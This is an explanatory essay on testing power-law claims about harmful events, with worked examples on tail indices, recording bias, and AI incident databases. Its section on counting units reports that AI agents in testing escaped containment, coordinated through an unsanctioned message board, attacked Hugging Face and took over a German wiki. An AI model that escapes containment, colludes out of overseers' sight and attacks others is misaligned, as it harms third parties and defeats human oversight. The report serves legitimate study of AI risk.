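# Testing power-law claims about harmful events when the record is small

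## What a power-law claim says about large harms

In the study of harmful events, a power law describes how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. In 1948 Lewis Fry Richardson showed that the frequency of wars falls roughly as an inverse power of the number of casualties. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) extended his work to terrorism in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. Other researchers have claimed the same pattern for epidemics, earthquakes, solar flares and the populations of cities.

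City populations illustrate what a power-law claim implies about the largest events. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch took the 600 largest cities in the United States, which had an average population of about 166,000. A bell curve with that average would predict a largest city of about 780,000 inhabitants, but New York had eight million. A power law fits the same figures closely, including New York. If deaths per event are distributed like inhabitants per city, someone who has seen only the smaller events and reasons from their average will not expect the deadliest one.

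### Terms and formulas

The severity of an event is the size of its harm on a numerical scale, such as deaths, money lost or number of victims. Analysts can choose the scale. For example, they can count the injured with the dead, or divide a war's deaths by the population of the countries that fought it. The exceedance probability of a severity x is the chance that an event is at least that severe, written P(X ≥ x).

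Hardly any record follows a power law down to its smallest events, so analysts pick a threshold, u, and model only the events above it. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), a standard work on method, calls this threshold x_min. The events above the threshold are the tail events, and their number, k, is the sample size for any statement about the tail. In the terrorism record, 9,101 attacks killed at least one person, but the power law was fitted only to the 547 that killed twelve or more.

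Above the threshold, a power law has the form

P(X ≥ x, given X ≥ u) = (x/u)^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Differentiating gives the probability density, which describes how likely severities very close to x are, as opposed to all severities from x upwards:

f(x) = (α/u) · (x/u)^(−(α+1)).

The exponent in the density formula, α + 1, is called the density exponent. The formula for the probability of exceeding a given size has exponent α. Both formulas describe the same tail, and people often confuse their exponents.

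Several other distributions can look like a power law over part of their range. The table gives their densities above the threshold, leaving out the constants that make each total 1.

| Distribution | Density above u | Class of tail |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^(−(α+1)) | fat |
| Log-normal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) | heavy, not fat |
| Stretched exponential (0 < β < 1) | x^(β−1) · exp(−λx^β) | heavy, not fat |
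| Power law with cut-off | x^(−(α+1)) · exp(−λx) | thin, though only at the far end |
| Exponential | exp(−λx) | thin |

Severity x is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, describes the log-normal as a sort of power law whose exponent slowly increases with x. On logarithmic axes, its density falls with a local slope of 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ². With σ = 3, a tenfold increase in severity steepens that slope by only about 0.25, so a plot covering two or three such increases will look almost straight.

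The stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential when β is below 1 and is identical to it when β equals 1. A power law with cut-off behaves like a pure power law at severities well below 1/λ and then drops exponentially, so an analyst whose whole record lies in that lower range sees no sign of the drop.

### Heavy, fat and thin

The last column of the table depends on definitions that vary between authors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability decays more slowly than any exponential, and thin-tailed if it decays exponentially or faster. Fat-tailed is a narrower term than heavy-tailed and means that the tail approaches a power law at large sizes. More exactly, the exceedance probability equals x^(−α) times a factor that varies ever more slowly, such as one that settles to a constant. As Corral stresses, every fat-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed.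 The converse is false, and the log-normal is the standard counterexample.

Some writers use these terms differently. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) uses "fat tails" for the power-law class and for extremely thick tails in general, and "thick tails" for anything with more extreme values than the bell curve. He avoids "heavy" altogether. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) sorts all distributions into two classes, thin and fat. This two-class scheme has no proper place for the log-normal, which a section heading in Taleb's book describes as neither thin nor fat.

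When Corral writes that distributions which are "not fat-tailed" could explain deaths in epidemics equally well, he has the log-normal in mind. Readers who know only the terms "fat-tailed" and "thin-tailed" could easily misreport him as saying that epidemics are thin-tailed. A log-normal has a finite mean and variance, but it can still produce events thousands of times larger than the typical one. Under a log-normal, as under a power law, if two independent events together cause an exceptionally large total, nearly all of it most probably came from one of them. Thin-tailed distributions lack this property.

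### What the tail index decides

Under a power law with index α, raising the severity threshold tenfold makes events at or above it 10^α times rarer, whatever the starting threshold. That factor is about 5 when α = 0.7 and about 25 when α = 1.4. Clauset and colleagues obtained these values, after conversion, for wars and for deaths in terrorist attacks, respectively. If the threshold rises a thousandfold, events become about 126 times rarer with α = 0.7 and nearly 16,000 times rarer with α = 1.4.

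The expected harm from events of a given size depends on both their severity and their rarity. If severity is divided into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, events in each band are ten times as severe as those in the band below and 10^α times as rare, so the band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much expected harm. At α = 1.4, each band contributes about 40 per cent as much as the one below, and the sum converges. At α = 0.7, each band contributes twice as much as the one below, and the sum grows without limit.

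Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives by integration that the mean is infinite if the tail index α is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or below. Where the mean is finite, the average severity of a tail event is u · α/(α − 1), where u is the threshold at which the tail begins. This average is 3.5 times the threshold at an index of 1.4, 6 times at 1.2 and 11 times at 1.1, so as the index nears 1, small differences in it produce large differences in the average.

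Any finite record of losses has a finite average, even if the power law behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that an infinite mean makes the average from one record an unreliable guide to the average from the next, because a record will occasionally contain an event large enough to dominate the total. If the index α is below 1, the average also tends to rise as the record lengthens, because the typical largest event among n grows in proportion to n^(1/α) and the total grows at the same rate. At α = 0.7, ten times as many events bring about 27 times the total harm, so the average is about 2.7 times as high.

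An index between 1 and 2 gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. Averages still converge, but slowly. At α = 1.4, an analyst needs about eleven times as many events to halve the typical error of an average, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. The standard deviation of the record will be finite, but it will mostly reflect the largest event. Harm is also very concentrated. Newman's formula for the share of a total held by its largest members implies that, at this index, the worst 1 per cent of tail events account for about 27 per cent of the harm, and the worst tenth for a little over half.

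### Which exponent a paper reports

Many authors publish the density exponent and call it α too. The figure usually given for deaths in terrorist attacks, 2.4, is a density exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman define α through the density, and their formula for the exceedance probability has exponent α − 1. The tail index for terrorism deaths is therefore 1.4. The two exponents are easy to confuse in the original terrorism study, because Clauset, Young and Gleditsch state the law as P(x) ∝ x^(−α), give 2.38 as the value for deaths, and then plot the exceedance probability, on which the fitted line has a slope of 1.38.

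Someone who mistakes 2.4 for the tail index will think attacks ten times as deadly are 250 times rarer, when the fit makes them 25 times rarer, and will wrongly suppose that the variance is finite. The safest way to identify a published exponent is to check the formula beside it. If there is no formula, the reader can check the value at which the author says the variance becomes infinite, which is 3 for a density exponent and 2 for a tail index. The term "tail index" can also mislead, because Corral uses it only for 1/α, which rises as the tail gets heavier. From here on, α is always the exponent of the exceedance probability.

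### The ceiling that the formula lacks

Every real harm has an upper bound. A war or epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and a theft cannot take more money than exists. A bounded quantity has a finite mean and variance whatever its power-law index, so an infinite mean is strictly a property of the formula, not of real harms.

How reassuring the bound is depends on the index α. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and any event that the formula puts above a ceiling kills exactly the ceiling number. At α = 1.4, the average tail event kills about 3,500 people whether the ceiling is 100 million or a billion. At α = 0.7, the average is about 103,000 with the lower ceiling and about 208,000 with the higher. The ceiling makes this mean finite but also mostly determines its value, and choosing the ceiling requires a judgement about the worst possible event, on which the record provides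 no information.

The data also cannot show where the ceiling lies if every recorded event falls far below it. Corral checked this for a list of historical epidemics, the largest of which is the Black Death. Applying a transformation proposed by other researchers, with the world population as the limit, changed even the largest value by less than 1 per cent and left the fitted curve practically the same. The real ceiling may also be much lower than the world population if geography or the nature of the harm limits an event's size. That is a reason to consider a power law with a cut-off, but deciding where to place the cut-off requires separate evidence.

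### Reserves, cover and waiting

An insurer must hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that for a given expected loss a more variable loss requires a much larger buffer. They add that with sufficiently heavy tails diversification fails altogether, because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. The arithmetic above shows where this happens. Premium income grows in proportion to the number of policies, while at an index of 0.7 tenfold growth in the number of claims multiplies the typical total by 27. Between 1 and 2 pooling still works, only more slowly than the usual formulas assume, and for a log-normal it works in the end. So "heavy-tailed", the word they use, is too broad for the breakdown they describe. Their claim about AI is in any case conditional: losses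 from AI agents could acquire such a tail if little effort goes into controlling it. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk.)

An insurer can cap its own losses by writing a limit into the policy. The loss above the limit then falls on the policyholder, a reinsurer or the state, and the price of covering it is very sensitive to the index α. If the limit is 100 times the threshold, about 11 per cent of the expected loss lies above it at α = 1.4, and about 57 per cent at α = 1.1. If α is 1 or below, no finite premium would cover losses above the limit unless someone first specifies a maximum loss.

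Proposals for AI insurance follow this division. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends a private layer for ordinary harms from AI agents and a public or pooled layer for systemic shocks. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), limits and exclusions already leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

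A shared cause can produce large losses even when each claim is modest. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model on which many firms depend. Everyone who relies on the model has a claim at the same time, the possible total grows with the number of users, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than any buyer would pay. Whoever compiles the record could count such a failure as one enormous event or thousands of small ones, depending on how they define an event, and that definition changes the apparent tail.

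Regulators have to decide whether they can wait for incidents before they act. If the tail is thin, waiting is defensible, because the early events are a fair guide to the rest. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* describes harm in this case as the accumulation of many events, none of which can change the total much by itself. If the tail is fat, the early record is likely to look reassuring. With the earlier threshold of 1,000 deaths, index of 0.7 and ceiling of 100 million, the chance that none of fifty independent tail events kills a million people or more is about two in three. The average event in such a record would be expected to kill some 16,000 people, while the true average is 103,000.

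A fat tail does not settle what a regulator should do, since precautions have drawbacks and the tail index does not show whether they would work. A log-normal with a large σ might justify much the same caution. But Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves which fit the recorded events equally well can give enormously different frequencies for larger events. An underwriter pricing ordinary claims may be able to tolerate that ambiguity, but a regulator worried about a disaster larger than any on record has to ask how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the choice of curve.

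## Checking whether the incident record can support a tail estimate

Fitting a power law requires a list of severities, and the result is meaningful only if the list meets some conditions. Every severity has to be an amount on the same scale. An event's chance of being listed must not depend on its size, at least above the threshold. Each event should appear once, and the circumstances that produced the events should have stayed roughly the same. No record of harm meets all of these conditions perfectly. The historical record of epidemics, for example, has gaps. Records of AI incidents fall short on every condition, so they illustrate well what analysts should check before fitting a power law.

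### Three records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near harms from AI systems. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The harm may be alleged rather than proven. When they wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. As of November 2026, the database's *AI agent system developers* page lists incident numbers up to 1846, though the numbers are not an exact count of incidents.

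The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automatic record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A language model sorts clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In November 2026 the OECD put the total at about 18,935. An earlier count by Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of those entries had no actual harm to measure.

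According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents taken from the AI Incident Database. It is therefore not a third independent record. Its main addition for studying tails is a set of severity ratings.

The OECD monitor lets users filter incidents by kind of harm, such as death, physical injury or psychological harm, but these categories don't measure the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database relies on add-on classification schemes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names the CSET scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, as one of the two most prominent. The database's *CSETv0* page covers about a hundred incidents classified under an older version of that scheme, with two annotators for each. The annotators rated the harm as negligible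 in 46 incidents, minor in 19, moderate in 12 and severe in 6, and could not rate 16. Every grade above negligible includes harm that nearly occurred, so an incident in which nobody was hurt can count as severe. The annotators were sure that harm had occurred in only 41 incidents.

A language model grades the Tracker's incidents. Mylius (2025), who designed the procedure, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A first call to the model summarises the reports and identifies the harms. A second call rates the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The second call receives only the structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* defines the scale as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). After spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents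 might have a rating one or two grades away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published.

### Grades in place of amounts

Grades put harms in order but do not give the ratios between them, and the tail index depends on ratios. Suppose the number of incidents falls by a factor r with each step up in grade, and each step multiplies the harm by a factor m. Events m times as severe are then r times as rare, so m^α = r, and

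α = ln r / ln m.

If counts fall fivefold per grade and each grade means ten times the harm of the one below, the index is ln 5 / ln 10 = 0.70 and the mean is infinite. If each grade means three times the harm, the same counts give an index of ln 5 / ln 3 = 1.46 and a finite mean. Using the grade numbers themselves as severities does not avoid the problem, since a scale that stops at 5 has no tail.

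Numerical bands for the grades would help. MIT FutureTech published a set for an expert survey, drawing on the work of CSET and Mylius, though the Tracker's current bands may differ. For financial loss, grade 2 runs from $10,000 to $1 million, grade 3 from $1 million to $100 million, and grade 4 from $100 million to $10 billion. Each of these grades spans a factor of 100, so a fivefold fall in counts from one grade to the next implies an index of 0.35. The next grade starts at $100 billion, which leaves losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a grade. For physical harm, grade 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths and grade 4 goes up to a million, so no single m fits the scale. An analyst who knows the edges of the bands can still fit a power law to the counts, but four or five bands provide very little evidence on whether the tail is a power law.

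The actual financial ratings raise a further doubt. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the Tracker's export of 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had grade 1 and ten had grade 5. On MIT FutureTech's bands, each of those ten would have cost at least $100 billion. Ten losses of that size would be hard to overlook, so either the model was not following these bands or it graded potential losses as well as actual ones. The AI Incident Database later listed a reported $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which would only reach grade 4. From grade 1 to grade 5, the count falls by an average factor of about 3.3 per grade. That would imply an index of 0.26 if each grade means a hundredfold increase in harm, 0.52 if it means tenfold and 1.08 if it means threefold.

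Giudici and colleagues accept that the grades only express an order, and measure concentration instead. For each of the ten kinds of harm, they count the incidents at grades 1 to 5, separately for harms that the Tracker labels direct, indirect and inferred. They calculate how unevenly the counts are spread over the grades, using multidimensional versions of the Gini index, a measure of inequality best known from studies of income. On one of these versions, environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, and malicious content lowest, at 0.359.

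High concentration in this sense means that most incidents share a grade, not that a few incidents do most of the harm. Environmental harm scores highest because almost every incident is graded negligible for it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with a higher grade for direct environmental damage. If every incident had the same grade, the study's formula would give 0.462, practically the published figure. The result would be the same whether that grade was negligible or catastrophic, because the formula ignores the order of the grades. Giudici and colleagues caution that higher values do not by themselves indicate greater severity. They also report a simpler measure that uses the order of the grades. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content highest and environmental harm lowest.

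A Gini index calculated from actual amounts would be more informative, but it would still not be a tail index, because it summarises the whole distribution. For a pure power law with tail index α above 1, the Gini index is 1/(2α − 1), or 0.56 when α is 1.4. A log-normal with σ of about 1.08 has the same Gini index but a much lighter tail.

None of the studies and databases discussed here includes a fit of a power law, or of any rival distribution, to the severities of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues use log-normal distributions to express their uncertainty about yearly totals, not to describe how large single events are.

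Anyone attempting a fit would first have to extract amounts from the reports. This looks feasible for money. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a summary by the database's editor, lists scams that cost individual victims $13,000, $14,000 and nearly $1 million, and a platform linked to scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* supports starting with money, since it describes data on tangible harm as more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm. The number of people harmed is another possible scale, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* charts incidents only against thresholds of 1,000 and 1 million people, and includes people who were exposed to a risk but not harmed.

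### When recording depends on size

An incomplete record can still be usable. If a database picks up one event in ten whatever the size, the number of tail events, k, shrinks but the shape of the tail stays the same. The trouble starts when the chance of recording depends on severity. Suppose the true density above the threshold is proportional to x^(−(α+1)), and an event of severity x has a chance proportional to x^b of entering the record. The density of the recorded events is then proportional to the product:

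x^(−(α+1)) · x^b = x^(−((α−b)+1)).

The recorded events also follow a power law, with index α − b, as long as b is smaller than α. If b is positive, the recorded events have a heavier tail than all the events that occurred.

Suppose losses above $10,000 have a true index of 1.4 and b = 0.5, so that a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to enter the record. If 1 per cent of $10,000 losses enter the record, then 10 per cent of $1 million losses do, and so do all losses of $100 million or more. The expected numbers for 100,000 losses are as follows.

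| Loss of at least | Losses that occur | Losses on record |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 1,556 |
| $100,000 | 3,981 | 196 |
| $1 million | 158 | 25 |
| $10 million | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Losses ten times as large are actually 25 times rarer, but in the record they are only about eight times rarer, which corresponds to an index of 0.9. The true mean loss is $35,000, but an analyst who trusted the record would conclude that it is infinite. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect the error, because the recorded losses do follow a power law over this range. The record shows the true index only above $100 million, where recording is complete. Only about one loss in 400,000 is that large, so raising the threshold to avoid the bias would leave nothing to fit.

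Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. They note that biases at these stages multiply, so the exponents in the formula above add. If the chance of passing each stage grows only as x^0.1, the six stages together give b = 0.6.

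The bias can also go in the other direction. News-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Such a system could do a great deal of harm in total without any journalist reporting it. If many of the largest harms are like this, b is negative at the upper end and the recorded tail is too light.

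Analysts cannot estimate b from the record alone, because an observed index of 0.9 could come from a true index of 0.9 with even recording or from a true index of 1.4 with b = 0.5. They need an outside source with near-complete coverage, such as compulsory crash reports for vehicles. They could also compare two databases and use the overlap to estimate how many events both have missed, but the standard method assumes that the databases find events independently. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on much the same sources. If so, events in one are likely to appear in the other, and the method would underestimate how many are missing.

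Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on total harm. Their main example is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, them. They estimate about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, using figures published by OpenAI and data on chatbot use. After removing duplicates and stories about general trends from the OECD monitor, they found one individual case of physical harm in 2024 and three in 2025. They call the bound "hard", which seems too strong for databases that accept alleged harms and list some events more than once. In an appendix, they claim only a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound on total harm does not bound the tail index, because adding the missing small events would raise the index and adding missing large ones would lower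 it.

### One attack or seven hundred

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

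The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) records all this as one incident with 12 reports. The OECD monitor has at least six entries on it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) added a compromised customer account at a second company. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the attack with incidents involving models from Anthropic and Meta, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the takeover of a German programming site. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this happens partly because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so later articles about an event can end up as a separate event.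 When they searched it for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025, they got 77 matches, which reduced to the three individual cases mentioned above.

The choice of unit can change the index greatly. Suppose a record has 100 events above the threshold, ten of which are at least ten times the threshold. The count falls tenfold as severity rises tenfold, so the index over that range is 1. Now suppose the record also includes an attack that did 700 times the threshold amount of harm in total. If it counts as one event, the counts become 101 and 11, and the index is 0.96, which implies an infinite mean. If it counts as 700 events of exactly the threshold size, the counts become 800 and 10, and the index is 1.90, which implies a finite mean. The second way of counting also exaggerates the evidence, because standard fitting methods assume that events are independent, and 700 agents that coordinate through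 a message board provide much less evidence than 700 unrelated attacks would.

What counts as one incident varies even within one database. The AI Incident Database lists three breaches by Anthropic's models during security evaluations as separate incidents, but lists unsanctioned actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute as one. It also has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people, or about $1,400 each, and one for a scam that took $14,000 from a woman in Ontario. Measured by loss per entry, the Taiwanese scam was about 2,000 times as severe as the Ontario one, but measured by loss per victim it was about a tenth as severe.

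The AI Incident Database also groups a new incident under the first report, as a "variant", if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This is sensible for a catalogue of ways AI can fail, but it is a problem for a tail estimate. Most of the repeats are probably small, so leaving them out makes the tail look heavier.

The right unit depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how often a single agent misbehaves should count agents. An insurer whose customers all rely on the same model should count everything with a common cause as one event. Grouping by cause also works better for estimating the tail of total harm, because splitting breaks up the events that make the tail heavy. Grouping still requires judgement, since a narrow reading of "common cause" would separate the takeover of the German site from the attack on Hugging Face and a broad one would join them. Analysts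 can at least choose a rule before fitting, then repeat the fit with a different rule and report how much the index changes.

Deciding on the unit would not determine how severe the attack was. According to the first OECD entry, the agents stole no customer data. The numbers of agents and messages are known fairly well, but they measure activity rather than harm.

### Systems and uses that change

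A single tail index describes events from one fixed distribution, but AI systems and their use changed a good deal even during the two years of the chatbot example. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Over the same period, on their reading of OpenAI's figures, the share of undesired replies in difficult conversations about self-harm fell from about 60 per cent to 8 per cent. The estimates are rough because they apply one company's figures to every chatbot, but the changes are large.

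More use by itself makes events more frequent without changing α. Changes in what the systems can do may affect both the frequency and α. An agent that can break into other companies' computers can cause a different range of harms from a chatbot that gives one person bad advice.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the tail events in a record come from older systems with an index of 2, and 5 per cent from newer ones with an index of 0.7. The pooled record has an index of about 1.7 between the threshold and ten times the threshold, and about 1 over the next tenfold range. Further out, the index approaches 0.7. Only about 2 per cent of the events lie beyond ten times the threshold, so a fit to a small record would give an index close to 1.7. If the newer systems then replaced the older ones, the index for future events would be 0.7.

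Pooling can also create a power law that does not exist in any single period. Let severities in each period follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, and let λ vary between periods according to a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, with shape α. The exceedance probability for the pooled record is

P(X ≥ x) = (1 + x/s)^(−α),

where the constant s sets the scale. For large x this is a power law with index α, even though every period had a thin tail. It is not obvious which tail a forecaster should use. If the conditions of the coming period are known, the thin one applies. If λ could take any value in its historical range, the pooled one is the better guide.

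Splitting the record by period or by type of system and comparing the parts is a natural check, but it leaves even fewer tail events in each part. The time pattern in the databases also depends partly on how editors work. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, some of them for events from years earlier. One cluster concerns Kosovo. After noticing reports of manipulated media around an election there, he looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Trends in severity need the same caution. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of negligible ratings for toxic and malicious content has fallen over the past seven years. The incidents may have become worse, or contributors may have stopped submitting trivial ones. Sorting incidents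 by event date instead of entry date removes the effect of late entry, but it does not correct for editors having searched some years and countries more thoroughly than others.

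## Estimating the tail index from a few large events

Once an analyst has a usable list of severities and a threshold u, the tail index α is the only unknown in the power law. Analysts usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the α that makes the recorded severities most probable. The calculation is short, but with few tail events the estimate is very uncertain. The plausible range often includes both values of α that imply a finite mean severity and values that imply an infinite one.

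### The Hill estimator and its error

If the k tail events are independent, the probability density of the whole list is the product of the k separate densities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln L(α) = k ln α − k ln u − (α + 1) Σ ln(x_i/u),

where x_i is the severity of event i. As α rises, the first term grows and the last one pulls the total down. The best value is where the derivative, k/α − Σ ln(x_i/u), equals zero:

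α̂ = k / Σ ln(x_i/u).

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator, and the hat marks an estimate. Each logarithm measures how far an event lies above the threshold. It is 0 for an event at the threshold, 2.3 at ten times the threshold and 6.9 at a thousand times. Under a power law these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the estimate is one divided by their average.

The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The second derivative of ln L is −k/α², which gives a standard error of about α̂/√k.

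Suppose a record has 20 tail events, and the natural logarithms of their sizes, each first divided by the threshold, add up to 16.67. The estimated tail index is 20/16.67 = 1.2 and the standard error is 1.2/√20 = 0.27, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.73. If the index is 1.2, about one tail event in 4,000 is at least 1,000 times the threshold. That share is about one in 100 at the lower end of the interval and one in 150,000 at the upper end. The interval also contains 1, so whether the mean is finite cannot be determined from the record.

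The formula for the standard error is an approximation for large samples. Clauset and colleagues also give exact results for a threshold fixed in advance. With 20 events, the estimates average 5 per cent above the true index. Their standard deviation is 25 per cent of the true index, compared with 22 per cent from the simple formula. An exact interval for the example runs from 0.73 to 1.78, which is slightly higher than the approximate interval but no more informative.

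The formula assumes a continuous scale, but deaths are counted in whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues recommend either using an exact method for whole numbers or replacing u with u − ½. They found that this correction is accurate to about 1 per cent for thresholds of 6 or more. Without it, the threshold has to be about 100 for the same accuracy.

### The influence of a single event

Now suppose that one more event occurs, 1,000 times as severe as the threshold. The sum rises by 6.91 to 23.57, the number of events rises to 21, and the estimate falls to 0.89, so the implied mean changes from finite to infinite. Any added event above 76 times the threshold would bring the estimate below 1. An added event exactly at the threshold would raise it to 1.26.

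The two estimates are consistent, since the new interval, about 0.51 to 1.27, overlaps most of the old one. An analyst would have been overconfident to conclude that the mean is finite from the estimate of 1.2 before the event, or that it is infinite from the estimate of 0.89 afterward.

Errors in recorded severities also affect the estimated tail index, though taking logarithms makes them matter less. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, list historians' estimates ranging from 8 million to 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. If one of the 20 severities in the example were too low by that factor of 4.5, correcting it would lower the estimated tail index from 1.2 to 1.1.

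### How many events would settle the matter

Small differences in the index matter most near 1, where they are also hard to establish. If the estimate is 1.1, the lower end of the interval lies above 1 only if 1.96 × 1.1/√k is less than 0.1, which requires about 465 tail events. But if the true index is 1.1, about half of all estimates will fall below 1.1, so an analyst with 465 events has only about an even chance of ruling out an infinite mean, and would need about 900 events for a four-in-five chance.

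Clauset and colleagues offer about 50 observations as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate, and say that this makes estimates accurate to about 1 per cent. That figure is the average error over many samples. For a single estimate from 50 events, the standard error is 14 per cent of the index, so an estimate of 1.2 has an interval of 0.87 to 1.53. Fifty events may therefore be enough to tell an index of 0.7 from one of 1.4, but they would not settle the question in the example.

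### Why a straight line misleads

Many published exponents come from a simpler procedure. The analyst draws a histogram on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line by least squares and reads the exponent from the slope. Clauset and colleagues tested several versions of this on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. The table gives their results, converted to the tail index.

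| Method | Continuous data | Whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Line through histogram, bins widening with size | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Line through exceedance plot, equal bins | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Line through exceedance plot, no bins | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 1.50 | 3.46 |
| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 1.19 | 1.49 |

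The lines fitted to the histograms imply an infinite mean when the true mean is finite, even with 10,000 observations. This happens partly because analysts drop the empty bins, since zero has no logarithm. In the far tail, nearly all bins are empty and the rest usually hold a single event, so dropping the empty ones flattens the line. Least squares also gives a bin with one event as much weight as a bin with a thousand.

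Lines fitted to the exceedance plot give much closer estimates, but the errors that the software reports are wrong because least squares treats neighbouring points as independent when they share most of their events. The unbinned fit to the continuous data gave 1.4869 with a reported error of 0.0003, which put the true value of 1.5 more than 40 standard errors away. A high r², the share of variation that the line accounts for, is very weak evidence for a power law, although analysts sometimes cite it. Other curves produce high values too.

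Other simulations gave similar results for histograms. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen ran 50 trials with the same true index and the same number of values. Fitting a line to the whole histogram gave an average index of 0.59, and using bins of doubling width gave 0.78. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.017 between trials. In *The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes*, D'Huys, Berghmans and colleagues (2016) varied the sample size. For a true index of 0.6, maximum likelihood gave a reasonable estimate with 200 values, while the histogram method needed at least 100,000. For an index of 1.5, even a million values were not enough for the histogram method. Its estimates levelled off well short of the true index between 1,000 and 100,000 values, so an analyst adding data over that range could think they had converged.

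Another error occurs when bins widen with event size and the analyst does not divide each count by the width of its bin. The slope then equals the tail index, which is exactly 1 less than the density exponent. D'Huys and colleagues say that earlier studies have often overlooked this.

### Choosing the threshold

The calculations so far treat the threshold as known, but the analyst usually has to estimate it from the same data. A low threshold biases the estimate of the tail index by including events that do not follow the power law. Raising the threshold removes those events but increases the variance, because fewer events remain.

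For example, the distribution that arose earlier from pooling different periods has exceedance probability (1 + x/s)^(−α), which approaches a power law only at severities well above s. Suppose α is 1.2 and the record holds 317 events.

| Threshold | Expected tail events | Typical Hill estimate | 95% interval around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 138 | 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| 9s | 20 | 1.13 | 0.64 to 1.63 |

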